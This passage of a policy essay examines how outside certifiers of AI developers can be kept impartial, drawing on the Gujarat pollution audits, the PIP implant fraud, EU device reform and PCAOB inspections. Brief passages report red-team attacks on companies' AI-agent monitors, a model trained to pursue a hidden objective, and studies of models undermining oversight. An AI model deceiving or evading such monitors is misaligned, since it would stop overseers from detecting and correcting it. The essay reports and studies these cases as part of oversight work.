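Letting the client veto one name would meet some of those objections but bring back some of the bias. Take the unsafe AI model from the earlier calculation, which an impartial certifier passes 16% of the time. Suppose there are also a strict certifier that passes it 7% of the time and a lenient one that passes it 31% of the time. A developer that can choose freely will pick the lenient one. A lottery among all three reduces the chance of a false certificate from 31% to 18%. If the developer can first strike out one name, it will remove the strict certifier, and the chance rises to about 23%. If a regulator can also strike out a name, it will remove the lenient one, leaving the impartial certifier and a 16% chance.

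### Six developers and very few evaluators

The White House accord does not stop any of the six companies from choosing its external auditor, setting the fee, or ending the contract after a critical report. Factories in Gujarat had much the same freedom under a pollution audit system that had more rules than the accord.

AI evaluators are unlikely to invent their results as Gujarat's auditors did. They have reputations to protect, and several developers and many researchers would read their work closely. The greater danger is that they will interpret a vague condition leniently in good faith. Random assignment and pooled pay would remove one reason for leniency, the wish to keep a client, but would do less about the sympathy that can grow while an evaluator works beside a developer's staff. The 80% fall in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to how much AI companies' certificates would improve.

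The small number of AI developers makes each one more important to its evaluator. A Gujarat audit team with a full load of 15 plants lost about 7% of its clients if one left. If three evaluators divided six AI developers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one could halve its income. But outsiders would easily notice if one of six famous companies dismissed its auditor. Duflo and colleagues thought that a concentrated market gives auditors better reasons to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggested this was not enough without regulators.

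A lottery also needs enough qualified entrants. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon takes different skills from testing whether it could sabotage its developer. If only one or two organisations can do a test well, drawing lots between them achieves little, and including unqualified ones would make the evidence worse. For now, it seems more practical for an agency to match evaluators to tests and draw lots when several are equally able. Training more evaluators would make lotteries more useful, but if developers still chose their own evaluators, it would also make it easier for them to shop for a lenient one, as drivers could in New York.

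Assignments would probably have to last longer than Gujarat's one-year audits. If a new evaluator needed eleven weeks to learn how a developer works, as long as METR's whole study of Anthropic took, that would take up about a fifth of a one-year term but only 7% of a three-year term. A longer term also gives evaluators more time to grow familiar with the developer and become lenient. Short, Toffel and Hugill's finding about repeat visits suggests a compromise in which the organisation stays for the whole term but some of the individuals change.

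Funding should be the easiest problem to solve. If a thorough evaluation cost $5 million, more than 5,000 times the fee in the Gujarat experiment, the hypothetical AI model that earns $20 million a week would cover it in less than two days. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could appoint the evaluators and set their fees. This would keep evaluations affordable for small developers, though the largest companies would pay for most of the work on their competitors.

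Some nonprofits already forgo fees. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations, although developers have given it free model access and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still need access to the models. A developer that can withdraw access at will has much the same power over a nonprofit as a factory had over an auditor it could replace. Free computing credits create a similar but smaller dependence, which a common fund could end by paying for the computing.

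Donors can also influence an evaluator. A donor who owns shares in a developer may prefer reassuring findings, while one who gives out of fear of AI may prefer alarming ones. Several donors with different interests, or grants that last for years, would make a nonprofit less dependent on any one donor, and a guaranteed period of access would make it less dependent on developers.

The six companies could set up such a fund and guarantee access without waiting for a law. But a voluntary scheme would be weakest when the evaluator had found something serious, because a company could leave as soon as it received an unwelcome report. Gujarat's factories could not opt out of their randomly assigned auditor, because the order came from a regulator that could close them.

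## Who checks the certifiers: accreditation and European product approval

Gujarat's back-checks tested auditors' individual readings. Most certification systems instead try to establish that a certifier is fit for the work, then trust its decisions. Europe has relied on this approach for medical devices since the 1990s, and two scandals showed how much it could miss.

### The chain behind a certificate

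A patient who receives an implant relies on several organizations to make sure it is safe. Experts at a standards body set the standard for a safe implant, and a certifier decides whether an implant meets it. An accreditation body assesses the certifier, and a public authority gives the certifier its legal status and can take it away.

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which is not allowed to make a profit or sell the services that certifiers sell. For medical devices, the national authority that designates certifiers as notified bodies usually also assesses them.

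Accreditors check whether a certifier's staff have the right qualifications, whether it has written methods and follows them, and how it handles conflicts of interest and complaints. They read a sample of files and usually watch the certifier's staff carry out an audit. They seldom retest certified products, so a certifier can keep its accreditation despite wrong verdicts that nobody has noticed.

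Accreditors of testing laboratories often also require proficiency tests, in which many laboratories measure identical samples and compare results. This works because the question of how much lead a piece of plastic contains has a correct answer, unlike the question of whether an implant is safe enough.

### What the certifier saw at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and sold them around the world. To save money, it filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French criminal investigators dated the start of the fraud to October 2002. PIP had hired its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm that Germany had designated as a notified body.

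Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* lists TÜV's three tasks under the EU's Medical Devices Directive, which were to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and return periodically to check that PIP was still following the system. TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008 and approved PIP each time. PIP knew about every visit in advance, and TÜV never examined an implant. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* counts 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

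The French government's medical products agency uncovered the fraud. It received information about possible problems in 2009, inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010, and found that many implants contained a gel different from the one in the certified design. PIP had sold nearly a million implants by then, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported an estimate of 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France had their implants removed.

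TÜV could have found the fraud in PIP's purchase records. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, according to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). PIP deleted its industrial gel purchases from its database, but did not falsify the entries for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits from November 2004 onwards, and some told investigators that verifying raw material supplies was one of the first steps in such an audit. Asking the approved supplier how much gel PIP had bought would have confirmed the problem. An unannounced visit would have too, because employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

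TÜV argued that this was easier to see in hindsight, because PIP bought many materials for many products. An auditor would have had to separate the orders for one gel, allow for existing stock and calculate how much each product needed. TÜV also said that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' implants, at a cumulative rate of around 0.04%. The first argument is weak for 2004, when PIP ordered none of the main ingredient and an auditor needed only to notice that.

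TÜV's qualified staff made scheduled visits to PIP and followed written procedures, so an accreditor could have approved of everything TÜV did there, even though none of it revealed what was in the implants.

### Thirteen years of litigation

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so many of the women sued its certifier. The courts disagreed about what a certifier owes to people who rely on its certificate but have no contract with it.

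Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. A district court rejected her claim in 2013, partly because TÜV had no duty to make unannounced visits or examine implants. An appeal court went further and held that certification exists to help manufacturers sell their products, so TÜV had not been acting in patients' interests.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, to interpret the directive. That court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) rejected the appeal court's view of the purpose of certification and held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. But it agreed that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. They had to take such steps only when they had evidence that a device might not comply with the directive. When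 a certifier must pay compensation remained a matter for national law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

French courts disagreed about TÜV's liability on much the same facts. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015. After the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling, the Aix court found TÜV liable in February 2021. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 to each for anxiety, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). These payments total about €40 million, before any compensation for physical injury. The court rejected claims from another 6,205 women because their documents did not prove that they had the certified model.

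In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. It treated the missing gel purchases as evidence that should have led to an unannounced visit. But it overturned the finding that TÜV was responsible from April 2001, because the fraud had not begun then and the discrepancy should have come to light at the November 2004 audit. In a companion case, the court also rejected a Paris court's decision to start TÜV's responsibility in September 2006, which had excluded several hundred women (Cour de cassation, 2023). It sent the unresolved questions to a court in Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two 2024 rulings that also accepted that the certifier could be liable.

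TÜV's lawyer complained that the courts were pursuing the company that checked PIP's processes, even though PIP had committed the fraud. PIP's founder had been convicted of defrauding TÜV. But both companies can be at fault, because one purpose of certification is to catch manufacturers who cheat.

This liability was a slow and unpredictable deterrent. More than 18 years passed between the audit at which TÜV should have noticed the problem and the ruling that established its failure. The duty to act on warning signs may also discourage certifiers from looking for them. TÜV lost in France largely because its auditors had checked the purchasing department, and a certifier that never opened the purchasing records might have had a better defence. Requiring certifiers to compare purchases with production every year would remove that advantage.

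### A hip implant that did not exist

PIP deceived its certifier, but in 2012 journalists from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested what certifiers would do with a dangerous product whose design was fully disclosed. They posed as a Chinese company and wrote a dossier for a metal-on-metal hip implant, modelled on one that its manufacturer had recalled on safety grounds in 2010.

In *Undercover action*, the BMJ's editor, Godlee (2012), described how the reporters approached 14 of Europe's 78 notified bodies for medical devices. The one that eventually received the dossier was satisfied with the design and said it would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions two provisional approvals, one in Slovakia and one in the Czech Republic. It adds that one certifier's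 representative claimed to be on the manufacturer's side rather than the patients', and that the certifier charged a different fee depending on whether the product passed.

*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul with a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. It had more than 1,000 clients, offered a competitive fee and told the reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients." According to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*, two certifiers in Turkey offered to loosen requirements to speed up approval.

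The test does not show how often European certifiers approved dangerous devices. The reporters did not submit the dossier to all 14, and no certifier issued a final certificate. A spokesman for SGS, one of the firms named, said its technical review would have caught the problem with an all-metal hip. The Czech certifier said it had complied with the law. But like a real manufacturer, the reporters needed only one lenient certifier, because a certificate from any notified body allowed a device to be sold throughout the European market.

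A real manufacturer could also have shopped around among certifiers without outsiders noticing. *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients with failed metal-on-metal hips, points out that manufacturers compiled the evidence themselves and paid the notified body, and that nobody had to publish it. National authorities had approved all the certifiers involved.

### Europe's repairs

The EU's first step, from 2013, was to have experts from the European Commission and other member states join national authorities when they assessed a notified body. A national authority might be lenient towards a certifier that employs its country's citizens, and outside experts have less reason to be. Europe had 78 notified bodies for medical devices at the time of the hip test and fewer than 60 by the late 2010s. Some of the remaining bodies lost permission to certify some kinds of device. Part of the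 drop came from bodies that merged or left the business voluntarily, not from failed inspections.

In September 2013 the Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. During those visits they were to check that the quantity of approved raw material matched the number of finished products, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

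A new Medical Device Regulation followed in 2017. It made several changes to the way certifiers work and the way authorities supervise them:

- Notified bodies must make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product.
- A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- Manufacturers may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.
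- Notified bodies must publish their standard fees.
- Authorities must review a sample of each notified body's assessments to see whether its conclusions were justified.

The ban on hidden refusals directly targets certifier shopping, because a second certifier that knows the first refused has a reason to look harder. The review of assessments extends supervision beyond the certifier's procedures to its verdicts. However, reviewers work mainly from the manufacturer's documents, so they might still miss a fraud like PIP's. Manufacturers also still choose and pay their notified bodies.

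The reform caused long delays. Every notified body had to apply for its status again, and the first succeeded in January 2019, about 14 months after applications opened. Fewer than 40 had qualified by the start of 2023. Manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years, and often had to provide more clinical evidence than before. Many applied late or sent incomplete files. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. Most devices on sale in 2023 still relied on the old directive (Lübbeke, 2023). The EU feared shortages, so that year it extended the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

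In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the system, in part by ending the automatic expiry of certificates after five years. Notified bodies would instead review devices periodically according to their risk. This would save work on devices with a long safe record, but the certifier would no longer have to make a fresh decision by a fixed date.

It is still unclear how much safer the reforms have made patients. The French medical journal Prescrire expected the stronger powers of 2017 to take several years to have an effect, and the delays have pushed that further back.

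### What inspections did to financial auditors

Financial auditing offers better evidence on whether checking certifiers changes their work. Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Besides reviewing a firm's procedures, its inspectors select individual audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

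Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States and use auditors at home, but China and several European countries refused to let American inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the year and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began, so national differences are less likely to explain the results.

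The threat of inspection also drove some auditors away. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law. Those who left tended to be of lower quality, judging by their reviews and their compliance with the new rules. The auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive.

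*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), by the same two researchers, examines how auditors responded after inspectors criticised their work on clients' financial controls. Auditors who received more criticisms later issued more unfavourable opinions, including to clients whose accounts contained errors at the time. This is some evidence that they were not simply becoming harsher towards every client out of fear. These auditors also charged higher fees, probably because they were doing more work.

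These studies rely on indirect signs of audit quality because they could not compare an auditor's opinion with the full truth about a company, whereas Gujarat's back-checks could do this for pollution. Other changes in the 2002 law could also account for some of the small auditors' departures. Still, the results are consistent across different groups of auditors. They favour inspections that examine individual files, but provide little evidence about accreditation that checks only qualifications and manuals.

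Inspections also depend on surprise. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen PCAOB information. Former PCAOB staff had helped the firm learn which of its audits inspectors would examine, and KPMG personnel then revised working papers for some of them. Advance notice had also let PIP's employees hide their gel from inspectors.

### Who could accredit AI evaluators

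AI has the beginnings of such a chain. The White House accord calls for external auditors, but no authority decides who qualifies. Desai objects that the accord does not define independence, and wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality review. Desai also argues that neither technical evaluators, who know how models behave, nor assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, are automatically qualified for the whole job.

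Evaluators have written a standard of their own, AEF-1, which sets terms for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends it and, in an open letter, cites early adoption by the research organisation Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. The Forum also asks for funding that would continue after an unwelcome finding, and for several evaluators at each company, free to explain where they disagree. AEF-1 could help an evaluator refuse bad terms, because a developer would have to explain why it rejected conditions that others accept. But the letter names no body that would check whether evaluators follow AEF-1, or that could stop them from claiming to.

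Accountants are also moving into AI certification. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI systems and created a standard called AIUC-1. The offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security, with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents. The tests recur every quarter, which suits products that change often. The offering mainly addresses the concerns of businesses buying AI agents, such as whether an agent will leak customer data. A firm could do this work well and still be unable to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

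An insurer has a useful incentive that an ordinary certifier lacks, because it pays claims when a product it approved causes harm. This incentive works for frequent, moderate losses but does much less for a catastrophe, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit or at its own bankruptcy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a fuller system. Its accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so that an evaluator could qualify in cybersecurity without claiming expertise in biology. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would oversee the programme. It would have government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

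The same proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of its four levels, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the two upper levels are not yet feasible. An accreditor could therefore confirm that an evaluator does the best work now possible, but the evaluator could still follow its procedures while the company hides what matters, as happened to TÜV at PIP.

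Several kinds of organisation could act as the accreditor.

| Possible accreditor | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An association of evaluators | Understands the tests | Members would judge their colleagues and could keep out competitors |
| The accountancy profession | Long experience with rules on independence and discipline | Little experience of testing for dangerous abilities |
| A national accreditation body | Does not compete with the certifiers | Needs an agreed standard to assess them against |
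| A government AI institute | Has technical staff and may see secret information about threats | Open to political pressure, and may evaluate models itself |
| A new board like the PCAOB | Could inspect individual audits and punish bad ones | Probably needs a law and several years |

Government institutes have begun to describe good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, so its standards could save evaluators from qualifying separately in each one. But European device approval suggests a risk in mutual recognition. If every member accepts every other member's certifiers, developers can look for the country with the weakest supervision.

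### The firms that would gain

Many of the people asking for accreditation would profit from it. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. AIUC would gain customers if its standard became an expected qualification, and accountants would gain a new line of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among its authors two people from AIUC, one from UL Solutions, a large product-testing company, and staff of nonprofit evaluators that could gain status and funding. It notes that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim and that their employers do not necessarily endorse it. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, one of those authors, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

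These interests could affect the design of a scheme, though they do not make the argument wrong, and people who do the work are often the first to see what is missing. Established firms benefit from requirements that are hard for newcomers to meet, such as long manuals and years of prior experience, whether or not those requirements improve anyone's judgment. They have less to gain from secret tests, published failures and a real chance of losing their accreditation. A scheme made up mostly of the first kind of requirement would deserve suspicion.

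### Testing evaluators with known answers

An accreditor could apply the method of the hip implant test to AI by building a model with a known dangerous ability or a hidden fault and having a cooperating developer send it to an evaluator as an ordinary job. Anthropic tried an open version of this in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed.

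That result also shows how hard it is to grade an evaluator fairly. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the access an evaluator receives shapes its whole method, and that the same model can give different answers to the same question. An accreditor would have to give every evaluator the same access and repeat the tests. Otherwise, its grades would partly reflect chance and how much access the developer gave.

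An accreditor would also need many tests to detect a modest bias. In the earlier model, the impartial certifier passed an unsafe AI model 16% of the time and the biased one 31% of the time. If the accreditor sent each certifier ten unsafe AI models and suspended any certifier that passed three or more, it would catch the biased one only 64% of the time and wrongly suspend the impartial one 21% of the time. If it sent 50 and suspended any certifier that passed 12 or more, it would catch the biased one about 90% of the time and wrongly suspend the impartial one about 10% of the time.

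Fifty convincing fakes would be expensive to build, and evaluators might learn to recognise them. But a few would be enough to expose an evaluator that approves almost anything. To detect subtler bias, an accreditor would probably have to check the files of real evaluations, as the PCAOB does with audits, to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Europe's experience is also a reason not to make every evaluator qualify at once. If accreditation took 14 months, as it did for the first notified body under the new regulation, developers would replace their models several times during the wait. Provisional accreditation would let existing evaluators keep working, as long as inspectors examined their first few reports closely and the status expired on a fixed date.

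## What outside evaluators of AI companies may see and publish

An evaluator can be qualified and impartial and still issue a false certificate, because the developer controls the evidence. Suppose the developer in the earlier example sends the evaluator a report that its safeguards stopped 496 of 500 dangerous requests. An evaluator with only this report can check little beyond the arithmetic, so if it approves the model, it is repeating the developer's claims under its own name. It can't tell whether the requests were easy, whether customers will get the same safeguards, or whether the developer ran other tests and left them out.

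Missing test results can mislead even a careful judge. In the earlier calculation, an unbiased judge who saw only the best of four results passed the unsafe model about half the time.

### Testing from outside and working inside

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release by sending requests through external interfaces and reading the answers. This shows fairly well whether a model refuses dangerous requests. But as GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out, the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. A company may give a new model to its own researchers months before the public sees it, or never release it.

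An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. During its study of Anthropic, METR learned when each model had become available to most of the company's staff. Brinsa considered these dates among the most useful in the assessment, because an outsider who watches only product launches would not know that an unreleased model was already helping to build its successor.

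Evaluators working inside companies have also found faults that they could not have found by questioning a finished model. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises from 2026 in which testers attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several at OpenAI, also in three weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

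### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that month, and in October it gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic also works with SecureBio.

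OpenAI followed on 16 November, making agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. Apollo Research and Transluce study how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026) set out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Scope and choice of questions | Veto, redaction and delay |
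|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Risk assessments; METR controls its methods and conclusions | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR's | Attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing alignment | More limited rights to publish than METR's |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Less than METR's | Specialist in biological risks | More limited rights to publish than METR's |
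| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Four agreed claims about whether models try to undermine oversight | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish findings, under the same redaction and delay terms |
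| METR at OpenAI | Samples and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed; METR sets its own priorities within that run | Same redaction and delay terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Same redaction and delay terms |

Google and Meta have also given outsiders some internal access. They joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. METR tested internal models and reviewed unpublished evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. SpaceX did not take part. Under the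 White House accord, Google, Meta and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire an external auditor.

The right to veto a report is more powerful than the right to redact it, because a veto can keep the public from learning that an evaluator found a problem. Anthropic held a general veto over METR's review in spring 2026 but had given it up by October. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reported that the company could no longer block METR's findings.

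No federal law stops any of these companies from ending its arrangement with an evaluator. A contract might require notice or a minimum term, but Apollo's pilot with OpenAI lasts only four months and Transluce's six weeks, so OpenAI can end either one by not renewing it.

### Who pays Accenture

METR accepts no fee, but Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

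Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion gives it some protection from pressure. Even if Anthropic's entire billion went to Accenture, it would provide only about 0.3% of the firm's income. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, could depend on Anthropic much more heavily. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and reassuring findings about a popular model could help it sell that service.

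### "Employee level" access at OpenAI

On 12 September, Sam Altman said he would give outside evaluators "employee level" access. The November pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators and was glad the work was happening at all, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

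Limits on an evaluator's access may affect its results. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did.

A developer could therefore benefit from restricting access. If an evaluator lacks the evidence to reach a finding, the developer may be able to release the model without receiving an unfavourable one. A certification rule could remove that advantage by treating a condition as unmet whenever the evaluator could not see enough to judge it. OpenAI's pilot has no such rule, but it lets Apollo explain publicly what it could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential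 part of the agreement.

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is sensible, since an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company stopped running a test after several bad results. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot find the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions.

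### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the most detailed example so far of what an outsider can learn and publish. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and it interviewed employees. Brinsa reported that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) listed this among the study's important limitations.

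Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with the wide uncertainty described earlier. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

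METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, but much less certain how much AI had contributed. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't judge that disagreement for themselves, because Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

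METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy matters more for ambiguous evidence than for a single clear measurement, because readers must trust METR to interpret the evidence fairly as well as report it accurately, and a slight bias has more room to affect an evaluator's conclusions.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. This is a useful protection because readers can give the November findings less weight than they would if METR had published the evidence. In the spring report on four companies, METR had told readers that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

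News coverage tends to omit these qualifications. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary did not mention the well-specified tasks, the wide range or the redactions.

### Parliament asks for the missing pages

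On 27 November a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, including the evidence Anthropic had redacted to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic refused on 4 December, in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

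The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

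Byrne's distinction is good, but sharing the evidence privately would still carry some risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Anthropic could limit the danger by letting a second evaluator or a few cleared officials read the report on its premises. These readers could then tell the public whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions.

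There is also a scientific argument for publishing more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. Companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop while people have to rely on judgments they can't inspect. Financial auditors can keep a client's records private partly because accountants already agree on how to read them. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so they need other researchers to see the evidence and dispute their methods.

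### Is METR independent enough?

METR is the best-known evaluator of AI companies, and there are reasons to doubt its independence from Anthropic. Its list of updates from October 2025 to November 2026 includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and systems, and three of OpenAI's. During the acceleration study, METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer.

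METR had a colleague without that conflict review the team member's work. That review could catch a slanted passage, but it would be less likely to reveal a question the team member never asked. A rule against joining a company soon after evaluating it would address the incentive more directly. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

METR's findings are better evidence of its independence. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in its review of the February Risk Report, and in November it questioned the company's claim to be below its own threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have done neither. But METR agreed that the overall risk was low, which was the conclusion Anthropic most needed.

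One innocent explanation for the large number of Anthropic reviews is that Anthropic publishes long Risk Reports and invites outsiders to criticise them. METR cannot review reports that other companies have not written. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which makes it less dependent on any one company, but it would still have a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult to work with.

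METR's size is a more serious weakness. Two and a half people cannot examine everything that matters at a company as large as Anthropic, so they must choose a few questions and rely on employees to tell them where to look. METR now has six people there, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it has also agreed to take on work at OpenAI. More staff would help, but they would need scarce skills. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

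METR also depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result, but the company could still remove a question after the work had begun. METR told readers about the change and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

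Anthropic is unlikely to dismiss METR openly, because journalists would notice and investors might worry. Those risks do less to prevent quieter pressure, such as refusing a few requests or offering the next assignment to another evaluator.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

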